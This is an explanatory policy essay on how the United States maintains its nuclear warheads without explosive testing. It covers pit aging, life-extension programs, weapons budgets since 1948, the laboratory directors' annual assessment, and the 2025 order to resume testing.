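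Decades later, aging has reduced the expected yield to 7 kilotons, which is 2 more than the secondary needs, so M = 2. Designers have no experience of parts this old, so the two uncertainties have grown to 2.0 and 1.5. That makes U = 2.5 and the ratio 0.8, and the primary fails the check. It might well work, but designers can no longer be confident that it would.

In this example, the growth in uncertainty lowered the ratio slightly more than the lost yield did. The ratio would have been 1.3 if only M had shrunk and 1.2 if only U had grown. The laboratories can therefore restore confidence by reducing U with better experiments or by raising M, for instance by replacing the boost gas more often, as the 2002 panel urged.

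The ratio depends partly on designers' judgment. If they simply added the two uncertainties, which is more cautious, U would be 2.1 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, and the ratios would fall to 1.4 and 0.6. A bigger problem is that U covers only the errors designers have thought of. In the early 1980s, Los Alamos tested its W80 warhead at low temperature and found a shortfall in yield that nobody would have included in U beforehand.

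At Congress's request, the National Research Council reviewed the method in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The reviewers called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" but stressed that it did not replace the laboratories' other ways of assessing warheads. A senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies panel that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal and "not a reality". According to the second panel, by 2012 some warhead types had fairly high ratios of margin to uncertainty and others fairly low ones. The figures for individual warheads are secret, so the public cannot check them.

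### How long a pit lasts

People worried most about the pit, since the country had lost its only large factory for making new ones. Only about one plutonium atom in 700 decays in 50 years, but each decay produces a helium nucleus and a uranium atom, which knock many other atoms out of place. Some of the damage repairs itself as atoms move back, a process called annealing.

Los Alamos and Livermore studied plutonium aging with old test data, laboratory experiments and simulations. They also mixed some plutonium with plutonium-238, which decays about 270 times as fast, to produce decades of damage in a few years. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) reported a minimum life of at least 85 years for the majority of pits in most warheads. That was about twice earlier official estimates, according to the Arms Control Association's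 *New Reasons to Reject New Warheads*.

JASON reviewed the studies that year and was a little more optimistic. It judged that the plutonium in most types of primary would last more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had clear ways of dealing with the other types. If pits last 85 years, none will need replacing before 2063, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, so the oldest are now about 48 years old.

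Later evidence has been less reassuring. After 2010 researchers began to see some effects of aging, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in samples they had aged artificially. In a two-page letter in 2019, JASON called for the country to re-establish pit production "expeditiously", and officials used it to help justify their plans for new factories. NNSA began a ten-year research program on aging in 2021.

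In its full study of March 2026, JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not call present performance into question. It expected the laboratories to update the margins and uncertainties for each weapon, according to pit age, by fiscal year 2030. JASON gave no new lifetime in years in the summary that NNSA released in August. NNSA has withheld the full report (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

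The evidence that pits work now is strong, but the evidence that they will work at 100 years is weaker because it depends partly on artificial aging doing the same damage as natural aging. Still, the findings count against the view that warheads would fail soon after testing stopped. Livermore's director warned senators in 1977 about chemical changes in the whole warhead, not only the pit. Inspectors have found such problems, and the laboratories have been able to repair them without a test explosion.

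### Replacing parts without drifting from the tested design

The laboratories renew a warhead type through a life-extension program, which replaces aged parts. Outside the primary and secondary, they can use new technology and test it fully. Inside, they have three options:

- refurbishment, in which they keep a part or make a nearly identical one
- reuse of pits or secondary parts from a different warhead that the military has already fielded
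- replacement with parts that draw on a tested design but differ from it in some way.

Even refurbishing a warhead can be hard. The W76 submarine warhead contains a material code-named Fogbank, which the government made in the 1980s and stopped making in the mid-1990s. When the laboratories needed more, they had trouble producing it and did not recertify the process until 2008. The 2012 panel blamed a loss of institutional memory. MacKenzie and Spinardi had argued in 1995 that this kind of knowledge fades without practice, but the knowledge lost here was about manufacturing, and test explosions would not have preserved it.

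Critics worry that many small changes will add up until the warhead is no longer the one the laboratories tested. To limit this risk, the 2002 panel recommended "change discipline", which means changing nothing without a strong reason and documenting every departure from the original. Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had given Carter similar advice. The panel thought the effects of such changes would build up so slowly that they might not matter for decades.

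In 2012 the second panel argued that critics were confusing different kinds of change. Aging is the only change in the nuclear parts that accumulates, and a life-extension program sets it back to zero. JASON reviewed the life-extension programs in September 2009 and concluded that similar methods could extend the warheads' lives for decades with no expected loss of confidence. It also warned that uncertainties would grow unless inspectors supplied better data.

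This reply is fairly convincing if the laboratories stay close to the original design. But the panels became more open to changing it. In 2002 the Academy treated changes to nuclear parts as risky and best avoided. Ten years later a later panel was willing to consider reusing and replacing those parts, partly to add safety and security features, though it cautioned that some of these improvements needed more scientific understanding than anyone had at the time.

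Making the parts may be harder than judging them. Los Alamos produced 31 pits for the W88 between 2007 and 2011. The government now plans to make 30 a year there and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. NNSA expects to complete the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, but Liang reports that some NNSA employees doubt this. The delay matters less if pits last a century, but JASON still advised building the capacity as insurance.

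### New warheads

The experts who defended stewardship largely agreed with its critics about new designs. The 2002 panel did not believe the laboratories could certify a new nuclear design without tests, unless the country accepted much less confidence in the weapon or went back to simple, early types of bomb. The panel thought that if the country needed an advanced new type, it would have to leave the CTBT to test the weapon.

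The restriction applies to the primary and secondary, so the laboratories can put a tested nuclear design into a new bomb or missile. The second panel's options also allow designs that differ somewhat from tested ones, as long as they stay within the range of past tests. The people who judge how far that range extends work for the laboratories that would design the warhead.

This question has become more pressing. GAO counts five warhead modernization programs under way and reports that NNSA is studying options for possible future military needs. The W87-1 is a modest change because it builds on a tested warhead, but its pits are newly made. Livermore's neutron experiment compared small samples of old and new plutonium, so it could not show how a complete new pit implodes. To judge that, the laboratories still rely on hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments, their computer codes and data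 from past test explosions.

### Designers who have never seen a test

A designer who was 30 during the last American test is 64 in 2026. In 2002 the Academy accepted that people without test experience would gradually take over, but did not think this had to be a fundamental problem, because they could learn from the records of more than 1,000 tests, better codes and new experiments. It thought the lack of new warheads to develop was a bigger obstacle to recruitment than the lack of tests.

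*Sustaining U.S. Technical Capabilities Under the CTBT*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2012 review, describes how the handover was going. The share of essential workers at the Energy Department's laboratories who were over 50 had risen from 34% to 40% in ten years. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2010, the number of people working on integrated computing fell by half at Livermore and by two thirds at Los Alamos. An earlier defense review had concluded that this decline threatened the laboratories' ability to check each other's codes.

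As one remedy, the panel pointed to Britain, whose weapons laboratory had designed a new warhead that the country did not intend to build, so that younger staff could practice under experienced designers. American laboratories had tried similar exercises, which staff liked, but had dropped them because of budget pressure and short-term targets.

Designers can also practice on the laser. Before a shot, a team predicts what a capsule will do, and afterwards it learns, often publicly, whether it was right. Gusterson found that nuclear tests trained and ranked young designers at Livermore in the 1980s. Laser shots are only a partial substitute for those tests, because a designer can be good at fusion capsules and still have poor judgment about an aging primary.

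A July 2026 GAO review found that NNSA had planned more carefully for its scientific facilities than for its staff. In 2024 the agency drew up a 20-year plan that ranked 46 investments in facilities. It had also collected the sites' estimates of the staff they would need, but had not fully assessed them and had no plans to do so. After GAO recommended that it complete the assessment, NNSA outlined steps it would take.

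## What the program cost and who received the money

Congress pays for nearly all of this work through one NNSA account, Weapons Activities. In the late 1990s the account received about as much each year, after inflation, as the country had spent on warheads in an average year since 1948. The 2027 request is more than three times as large. Most of the growth pays for factories, pits and warhead programs, which the country might have needed even if it had kept testing. Very little has gone to the experiments and computers that replaced tests.

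### Spending since 1948

The table gives spending in billions of dollars. The 2025 values use the consumer price index and assume 3% inflation in both 2026 and 2027. A broader price index would lower the oldest figures by several percent.

| Fiscal year | Dollars of the time | 2025 dollars | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average from 1948 to the mid-1990s | 3.7 (1996 dollars) | 7.6 | Warhead research, testing and production, without plutonium, enriched uranium or tritium |
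| 1995, the low point | about 3.2 | 6.8 | The whole account |
| 1997 | 3.9 | 7.8 | The whole account, with early work on a new source of tritium |
| Planned average, 1997–2010 | 3.2 (1996 dollars) | 6.6 | Stewardship and production, without tritium |
| 2010 | 6.4 | 9.5 | The whole account |
| 2016 | 8.8 | 11.9 | The whole account |
| 2020 | 12.5 | 15.5 | The whole account |
| 2025 | 19.3 | 19.3 | The whole account |
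| 2026 request | 24.9 | 24.1 | The whole account, with 4.8 from a separate budget law |
| 2026 enacted | 24.3 | 23.6 | The whole account, with 3.9 from that law |
| 2027 request | 27.4 | 25.9 | The whole account |

The long-run average and the plan come from Mosher, who studied the program for the Congressional Budget Office in 1997. The comparisons are approximate because what the account covers has changed over the years. It now includes security guards, secure transport and computer security, some of which earlier budgets may have counted elsewhere. No row includes the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry the warheads, which the Defense Department buys, or the cleanup of old weapons sites. In 1997 cleanup cost more than all the work on warheads.

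For 2026 the Department of Energy (2025) requested 28.8% more than Congress had provided the year before. According to *White House proposes 29% increase in nuclear warhead development and production* (2025), by the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes the spending, this was the largest percentage increase since 1962. The 2027 request included a further 35% increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That figure excludes the separate budget law, most of whose money NNSA planned to commit in 2026. Including it reduces the increase to about 13%. Congress may provide less, since the House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NNSA as a whole $5.7 billion less than it requested.

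In spring 1996, the Department of Energy published a long-term plan detailing the cost of stewardship, which President Clinton had promised to fund in 1995. Mosher put the cost at $61 billion from 1997 to 2010, including more than $5 billion for a particle accelerator to make tritium. Excluding tritium, the planned yearly average was 13% below the average since 1948. It was also below spending in the Reagan years, but above spending in most of the 1950s and 1970s.

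The promise returned spending to roughly its normal Cold War level while the country was shrinking its arsenal and designing no new warheads. Some supporters thought the comparison unfair, because safety rules, environmental rules and constant reviews meant that each dollar bought less work than before.

The number of warheads had little effect on the cost. Mosher estimated that keeping about 8,500 long-range warheads instead of 3,500 would add $190 million a year. Cutting to 1,000 would save only about $90 million a year on making parts, though it would also postpone the need for new tritium. Most of the money went to keeping laboratories and factories open with enough skilled staff, which cost about the same whatever the size of the arsenal.

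### How the laboratories shared the new facilities

In 1997 Congress gave $1.7 billion to stewardship, the scientific half of the program. About $1.1 billion of this went to the three laboratories in nearly equal shares. Mosher expected that through 2010 less than a tenth of stewardship spending would go to new facilities and most of the rest to running the laboratories.

The construction money was much less evenly divided. These were the department's estimates in 1997, in millions of dollars:

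| Laboratory | Facility | Purpose | To build | To run, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | National Ignition Facility | Fusion experiments with lasers | 1,199 | 116 |
| Livermore | Contained Firing Facility | Imploding mock pits indoors | 53 | 6 |
| Los Alamos | DARHT | X-ray pictures of imploding mock pits | 199 | at least 10 |
| Los Alamos | Atlas | Compressing samples with pulses of electricity | 49 | 4 |
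| Sandia | Process and Environmental Technology Laboratory | Better inspection and manufacturing methods | 49 | nearly 60 |

Livermore's share was about four fifths. The lab had designed only two of the seven warhead types that the country expected to keep, and a government task force had proposed moving much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere. A giant laser gave the lab a purpose that did not depend on how many of its warheads the country kept. The department justified the Contained Firing Facility similarly. The facility would produce poorer images than DARHT, but officials thought Livermore needed its own to attract designers and remain able to check Los Alamos's work.

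The government did not build two of the machines the laboratories proposed. Sandia hoped for a $350 million machine to study how radiation affects weapons. Los Alamos was a leading candidate for a $440 million successor to DARHT that would have photographed an implosion from as many as eight directions.

More recently the money has shifted toward Los Alamos, because it makes pits. The Los Alamos Study Group found that the 2026 request would raise the laboratory's funding from the Department of Energy by 18% to $5.8 billion, with the whole increase going to warhead work. About $5.1 billion would come from the Weapons Activities account. After inflation, that is nearly two thirds of the entire account's funding in 1997. Sandia's funding would stay at about $3.5 billion.

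### The price of the National Ignition Facility

The laser was by far the largest of the new projects. In 1997 the Department of Energy expected to build it for $1.2 billion and have it fully working in 2003. By the end of 1997 the department would have spent about $270 million, and it asked Congress for another $876 million in a single year to finish it.

In June 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson praised the project for being on budget and on schedule, but within about three months he had to announce that it was neither. Livermore had underestimated how hard it would be to assemble thousands of large optical parts in extremely clean conditions. In August 2000 Congress's auditors blamed poor management and weak oversight. They reported that completion had slipped six years to 2008 and that the expected cost, counting the related research, had risen from $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion.

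Livermore finished the laser in March 2009, at a final cost usually put at about $3.5 billion. A fair estimate is that the cost rose by about two thirds. People often say it tripled because they compare the final cost with the $1.2 billion estimate, which leaves out much of the supporting research.

In 1997 Mosher projected that the annual cost of the fusion program, which includes the laser, would settle at a little over $200 million once the government had paid for construction. NNSA has requested $914 million for 2027, more than twice Mosher's figure after inflation. The request includes money for work on an upgrade that will let the laser produce higher fusion yields, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed spending more on the upgrade than NNSA requested.

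### Whether a smaller program would have been enough

The program's critics objected to more than the cost. Ray Kidder, the Livermore designer who had challenged his laboratory's 1987 report, wrote an article in 1994 with Tom Zamora Collina, an arms control advocate, titled "Shopping Spree Softens Test-Ban Sorrows". They and other critics argued roughly as follows:

1. The laboratories had already tested the existing warheads thoroughly, so the job was to keep them as they were.
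2. Inspectors could find worn parts and factories could replace them, usually with parts made to the original specifications.
3. Primaries were the likeliest source of trouble, and DARHT and existing machines could study them.
4. Secondaries were stable, and a fault in one would probably reduce the yield without making the weapon useless.
5. The country therefore did not need the National Ignition Facility, its most expensive new machine.

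They also thought that a large research program would make other countries doubt that the United States had given up new weapons. India cited the laser and related work among its main reasons for objecting to the CTBT.

Mosher estimated the savings from two cheaper programs. The first would keep most of the new machines but concentrate weapons design at one laboratory, stop preparing to test in Nevada, and buy tritium from commercial power reactors. The second, "minimal stewardship", would make the same changes at the laboratories and in Nevada but build the accelerator for tritium, to avoid using civilian reactors for military purposes. It would also cancel every new test facility except DARHT, spend 20% more on new inspection methods, and make up to twice as many replacement nuclear parts.

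| Change | Savings, 1997–2010 |
|---|---|
| Move most design work to one laboratory | $2.1 billion |
| Stop preparing to test in Nevada | $0.9 billion |
| Cancel the National Ignition Facility | $0.9 billion |
| Cancel the other new machines except DARHT | $0.5 billion |
| Buy tritium from commercial reactors | $5.4 billion |
| Improve inspection and make more nuclear parts | −$1.1 billion |

Minimal stewardship would have saved $3.3 billion. Also using commercial reactors to make tritium would have raised the savings to about $8.7 billion, or 14% of the planned $61 billion. More than half of those savings would have come from the choice of reactors, which had nothing to do with science. The department later chose commercial reactors, and today it gets its tritium with the help of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The critics were disputing a fairly small part of the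 budget, though their version of the program would have cut deeply at Livermore.

Defenders of the full program argued that inspectors would eventually find a defect nobody understood, and that without good experiments the laboratories could not judge whether it mattered. The laboratories might then lose confidence in the warhead and ask for a test, so a cheap program could end the test ban. Defenders also expected a minimal program to offer too little interesting work to attract good scientists. The JASON advisers supported the laser for its scientific value and as a help in recruiting.

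Later experience supports the critics on the laser, since the directors assessed the warheads for a quarter of a century before it achieved ignition. It is weaker evidence on recruitment, because nobody knows who would have declined to work at a laboratory without a laser.

The critics greatly underestimated the cost of factories. Mosher assumed that doubling the output of nuclear parts would cost about $100 million a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, NNSA wants $4.9 billion for pit production in 2027 alone, up from $3.4 billion the year before. Minimal stewardship relied more heavily than the official plan on factories, which have proved the hardest part of the complex to rebuild. It might still have worked, because pits have lasted longer than people feared, but it would have cost much more than it appeared to.

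### A new warhead, proposed and dropped

In late 2004 Congress gave NNSA about $9 million to study a Reliable Replacement Warhead. Designers would accept a heavier warhead than those of the Cold War in return for wider margins, safer materials and easier manufacture. They would stay close enough to tested designs that they would not need a test explosion. Supporters hoped the country could then keep fewer spare warheads and run simpler factories.

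Los Alamos and Livermore competed for the design, as they had during the Cold War, and NNSA chose Livermore's version in March 2007. NNSA asked for $89 million for the following fiscal year, but Congress provided no money. By then the laboratories had reported that most pits would last at least 85 years, which removed the most urgent reason for a new warhead. The Obama administration dropped the program in 2009.

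The laboratories therefore could not freely use the stewardship bargain to develop new warheads. Congress had agreed to pay for maintaining weapons and for the science behind it, and many members saw new designs as a separate matter that might lead back to testing.

The idea has returned several times, however. NNSA planned a warhead that would fit both land-based and submarine missiles, stopped work on it, and got $53 million to restart it in 2019. That same year it replaced the project with the W87-1, which is for land-based missiles only. NNSA is now developing the W93 for submarines, and the Arms Control Association puts the 2027 request for it at $1.1 billion.

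### The New START deal of 2010

In July 2010 the three laboratory directors told senators at a hearing on New START that NNSA's funding had fallen every year since 2006. President Obama had signed the treaty with Russia that April to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It did not restrict research at the laboratories, but its supporters needed Republican votes to reach a two-thirds majority. Senator Jon Kyl, who had tried to loosen the 1992 limits on testing, wanted a larger commitment to the warhead complex first.

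The administration had started increasing the budget before the treaty was signed. In January 2010 Vice President Joe Biden wrote that the laboratories had been "underfunded and undervalued" for more than a decade, and he promised more than $5 billion extra over five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2020) reports that in May the administration sent Congress a ten-year, $80 billion plan to maintain and modernize the warhead complex, and that in November, before the vote, it raised the total to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion.

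The directors liked even the first version of the budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010) quotes George Miller, Livermore's director, telling senators, "I can't stress how positive a step" it was. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos called it a strong commitment but added that "we need to find ways to sustain our focus and commitment" in later years. Both said they could maintain the warheads under the treaty, and warned that failure to approve the treaty could hurt recruitment because scientists wanted to see Washington agree on a long-term plan. On 1 December, after the November increase, the three directors wrote to leading senators that they were very pleased with the new plan.

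The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted against it despite the extra $5 billion or so, though the money may have made the treaty easier for other Republicans to support. The extra money does not explain the directors' support, which they had given in July. The $80 billion plan was already public by then, so the hearings cannot show what they would have said without it.

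In 1995 the laboratories needed money to replace the tests they were giving up. In 2010 a senator used a treaty to get them more money, although they were not giving anything up. The Joint Chiefs had done something similar in 1963, when they made support for the laboratories a condition of accepting the partial test ban.

The administration could not guarantee the money once the Senate had voted. Congress passed a law in 2011 to hold down federal spending, and for several years the account received less than the plan had projected. In 2012 the administration postponed, and later canceled, a large plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos that had been one of Kyl's priorities, but the treaty stayed in force.

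The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* shows the 2016 budget request catching up with the plan. By 2020, however, Congress was providing $12.5 billion, about 30% more than the $9.4 billion to $9.8 billion the plan had projected for that year. No treaty was before the Senate then, so the increase had some other cause.

### Whether the payment has to keep rising

The 1995 promise of funding had no end date, because the laboratories would need to assess aging warheads for as long as the country kept any. The funding would have to keep up with wages and prices, pay to replace worn-out machines, and perhaps buy new ones to keep scientists interested. If the test ban itself were driving up the cost, spending on the scientific part of the program should have grown steadily.

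The table compares funding for the research that replaced tests with the rest of the account, in billions of 2025 dollars. The 2026 column includes money from the separate budget law.

| | 1997 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, experiments and computing | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Everything else | 4.4 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Total | 7.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 |

The research budget was therefore almost the same in 2026 as in 1997. Even with the increase requested for 2027, research would make up only about 5% of the growth in the whole account since 1997. The comparison is inexact because the 1997 figure includes some design work and running costs that NNSA now budgets separately. Correcting for this would show more growth in research, but far too little to explain the growth in the whole account.

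Part of the increase requested for 2027 is for new weapons, which have little to do with replacing tests. The research request includes $499 million for quickly designing and demonstrating novel weapons, some of them for attacking deeply buried targets.

Much more of the growth comes from aging factories. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, blamed "decades of underinvestment in production facilities" after the Cold War. Workers in Tennessee still process uranium and lithium in buildings from the 1940s. NNSA wants $8.8 billion in 2027 to modernize production, including the $4.9 billion for pits, and another $4.8 billion to run and repair its sites. Budgets in the 1990s were low partly because the country was putting off this spending.

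Ending the test ban would not remove these costs, since a country that tests still needs factories. The ban may have made some parts more expensive, because designers who cannot test have to stay close to old designs and their awkward materials. But many costly problems have nothing to do with nuclear explosions. In 2019 NNSA found that capacitors costing about $5 each might not last the planned 30 years in two modernized warheads. It decided to use better ones at $75 each, and expected the change to add $720 million to $850 million to the cost of the two programs.

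Foreign arsenals are the third cause. Williams told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States for the first time faced two nuclear rivals of comparable strength, and that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He said NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The agency is running seven warhead modernization programs at once, including one for a new cruise missile launched from ships or submarines.

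Spending driven by rivals is hard to separate from spending driven by aging in the budget, because a new pit factory serves both purposes. The target of 80 pits a year, however, reflects a decision about how fast to replace and add warheads, not the age of the old factory. The House Armed Services Committee's bill would set a further goal of at least 180 a year by 2050.

The Los Alamos Study Group has a less flattering explanation. It argues that contractors do more than 95% of NNSA's work and always want more of it, and that members of Congress want projects in their own states. Both armed services committees proposed adding money for particular sites in 2027, which is some evidence for the second point. But this pressure also existed in the 1990s, when budgets were low, so it can better explain why increases are hard to reverse than when they happen.

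The test ban will probably cost more in the next two decades, because the machines that replaced tests are now old. GAO notes that the main experimental facilities were about 20 years old on average in 2022, and NNSA warned in a review that many facilities would need rebuilding in the 2030s and 2040s. NNSA has published detailed cost information for only seven of the 46 investments it wants to make in scientific facilities, so Congress does not yet know how much it will cost to keep funding the program that replaced testing.

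## The annual assessment and the 2025 order to resume testing

The 1995 bargain gave the laboratory directors money and, through the annual assessment, a regular say on testing. President George W. Bush kept the assessment in 2001, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2002. It attracted little public attention for two decades. In October 2025, President Trump called for tests, though no director had publicly requested them.

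### The yearly procedure

The law puts the duty on four people, the three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces. The current text, in U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, is section 6117 of Title 10, where Congress moved it in December 2025. Each official assesses the warhead types for which he or she is directly responsible and must report:

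- how safe and reliable each type is, and how well it would perform
- whether the country needs an underground test to resolve a problem and, if so, which test and why nothing else would do
- which tests might be useful even though they are not necessary
- how ready the country is to carry out those tests.

The directors must also judge whether their scientific tools are good enough, and whether the factories can find and fix faults.

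The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) examined the 2005 and 2006 annual assessments. Each took about 14 months, so one began before the previous one had ended.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| By summer | Laboratory staff write a technical report on each warhead type, using inspections, computer codes and estimates of margin and uncertainty |
| By 1 December | Each director and the commander send their own report to their cabinet secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
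| By 1 February | The Secretaries of Defense and Energy send all the reports to the President, with their own conclusions |
| By 15 March | The President sends everything to Congress, with any comments |
| By 30 March | If the President has not done so, the directors and the commander brief the defense committees themselves |

Everything in the package is secret, so the public knows only what officials choose to reveal. Officials also use the word "certified" loosely. At the laboratories, certification is the original approval of a warhead, which lasts until the warhead is retired or the laboratory withdraws the approval. When a cabinet secretary announces that the directors have certified the stockpile again, he means they have judged that each type of warhead still meets its original standards.

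The commander's report is a second opinion that is only partly independent. He relies largely on a team of advisers who meet for about a week each June to question the laboratories, the armed services and NNSA. Most of the advisers have retired from the laboratories or the services, or have worked for large defense contractors. But unlike a laboratory director, the commander has no laboratory budget to protect, and he might one day have to use the weapons.

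### Protecting the directors' judgment

The directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so a President cannot simply dismiss them. But the Department of Energy awards those contracts and pays for most of the laboratories' work, which gives officials ways to apply pressure. Several rules make that harder:

- The Secretaries must pass on each report "without change". They can disagree in their own comments, but Congress sees both.
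- A President cannot keep a report from Congress by sitting on it, because of the briefing rule that Congress added in 2013.
- Each director must set up a "red team" to challenge the laboratory's findings, with experts from both of the other laboratories.
- A director who finds a serious problem must report it as soon as practicable. NNSA then has ten days to tell the President, both Secretaries and the defense committees.

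GAO found that red teams had a good deal of freedom. Their members could interview staff without telling managers, and some were retired, which made them harder to pressure. But they had no money for their own experiments, so they could find weak arguments more easily than they could fill gaps in the data. At Los Alamos their findings went only to the director and senior weapons managers, while the other two laboratories shared them more widely. The law also allows, but does not require, NNSA to create teams at one design laboratory to recalculate the performance of the other's warheads.

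NNSA officials also read drafts of the technical reports and comment on their accuracy. The agency instructs the laboratories not to use these reports to argue for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, a sensible precaution because a director could exaggerate doubts about a warhead to get a new machine. Directors may also have reason to understate their doubts, since reporting that a warhead needed a test would mean admitting that stewardship, which pays for much of the laboratory, had failed in an important case.

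### What a finding could start

Under the 1995 safeguards, a director's finding about a critical warhead could have started the process of leaving the test ban treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty, so the United States has no ratified treaty to leave, but such a finding could still lead a President to end the testing moratorium. Officials told GAO that if a warhead needed a test, they would notify the President and Congress at once rather than wait until December.

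A director can put a written request for a test before the President and Congress, and no Secretary can delete it, but a director cannot stop a test by finding it unnecessary. The legal prohibition on American testing lapsed when India tested in 1998, and the assessment law does not require a finding of need before a test. A President can therefore order a test even if all three directors consider it unnecessary.

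Other parts of the law discourage testing. One section directs the Secretary of Energy to keep warheads reliable without underground tests, and another lists as one aim of warhead maintenance "to further reduce the likelihood of the resumption of underground nuclear weapons testing". These provisions guide the Secretary's programs but do not forbid a test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes barring any test until the head of NNSA certifies that it is technically necessary. That would be a real change, but the head of NNSA is a political appointee whom the President can replace. A rule that depended on the laboratory directors' unaltered reports would be harder to get around.

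For now, Congress controls testing mainly through funding, and it has used that power cautiously. In 2020, after press reports that officials had discussed a test, the Senate's defense bill included $10 million to prepare for one, while the House voted to forbid spending on a test explosion. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had lobbied against the $10 million, the final bill included neither provision.

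### What the directors have found

No laboratory director is publicly known to have reported that a warhead needed a test. NNSA (2022) wrote that in each of the previous 25 years the three directors had found the stockpile safe, secure and effective and had concluded that further underground tests were not required "at this time". In August 2024 the head of NNSA said the country had "no technical reasons" to test, and officials said the same in 2026.

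This record is fairly strong evidence because it covers many directors at rival laboratories. Strategic Command has separately reached the same conclusion, and outside panels with access to the secret data have broadly agreed. The directors do not simply approve everything. GAO reported that they sometimes disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the technical reports had drawn attention to delays in inspecting warheads.

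The verdict, though, covers only whether the country needs a test. The directors must also list tests that "might have value", and the public cannot see how long those lists are. A director can believe that the country does not need a test and still think the laboratory would learn a lot from one.

GAO's account contains no case of an official pressing a director to change a finding. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because members of Congress had asked GAO to describe the procedure, not to look for pressure, and secrecy would probably hide most cases. Presidents also had little reason to apply pressure until 2025, since the directors' findings suited their policy of not testing.

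### The instruction of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programs, he had told the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that the announcement surprised many nuclear specialists. It was also unclear, and some people took Trump to mean nuclear explosions while others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and it regularly does so without exploding them.

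Trump's cabinet secretaries explained the order differently. On 31 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended "resuming testing", saying that nuclear conflict was less likely "if you know what you have and make sure it operates properly". Two days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "system tests" of a weapon's parts, with no nuclear explosion. In December it was still unclear what change of policy, if any, would follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

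Trump's 2018 nuclear policy review ruled out explosive tests "unless necessary to ensure the safety and effectiveness of the U.S. nuclear arsenal" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Under that policy, the directors' findings would have been central to any decision to test. His 2025 instruction instead referred to what other countries were doing, which the directors do not assess.

On 24 March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that the administration was still deciding how to carry out the order to resume testing. According to Reuters (2026), he said there had been no discussions about tests in the atmosphere but did not rule out underground explosions. He repeated the charge that Russia and China had secretly conducted underground nuclear explosions, and said this created an "intolerable disadvantage to the United States not testing".

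Both governments deny the charge, and some experts doubt it. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia has conducted experiments with a nuclear yield. Its 2025 report raised concerns about a lack of transparency in China. In April 2026 Williams, the head of NNSA, went further, telling a House subcommittee that State Department reporting indicated China had conducted explosive nuclear tests and tried to hide them. The public evidence does not settle whether this happened, partly because small underground explosions are hard to detect.

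What testing "on an equal basis" would involve depends on the size of any foreign tests. Russia and China may read the treaty as permitting hydronuclear experiments. If that is all they have done, an equal test could be an experiment with a yield of a few pounds of TNT. In 1995 the JASON panel saw no need for the United States to conduct such experiments. DiNanno said that the administration had not decided "how or what any testing program would look like".

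Two days after his testimony, Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Asked whether he saw a military need for warhead tests, he endorsed the latest annual finding that the arsenal was reliable. Military Times quoted him as saying that the departments had "the capabilities and sufficient testing" to satisfy themselves about the warheads. He also promised to keep watching the question closely.

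### Technical need and political reasons

Wright told the same committee on 13 May that the laboratory directors and the Strategic Command chief had again certified the warheads on the basis of non-explosive tests, but he added that "there may be other reasons" why the President might want a nuclear test. Williams agreed that testing had a technical component as well as "a geopolitical and a political component", and said the decision was the President's. The Russian state agency TASS reported both statements and also wrote that Williams opposed resuming tests and was prepared to advise the White House against it.

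People have given at least four reasons for a test, and the directors' reports deal directly with only one of them.

| Reason for a test | Who has given it | Does the annual assessment cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| To make sure that existing warheads work | Hegseth, 2025 | Yes, and the directors have found no need |
| To develop new weapons | Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, 2024 | No, only types already in the stockpile |
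| To match Russian and Chinese tests | Trump, 2025; DiNanno, 2026 | No |
| To gain an advantage in arms control talks | Advocates of a test, 2020 | No |

O'Brien's reason is technical, but it concerns weapons the country might want later. A director could truthfully report that every existing warhead works and also believe, as a National Academy of Sciences panel did in 2002, that a very different design would need a test.

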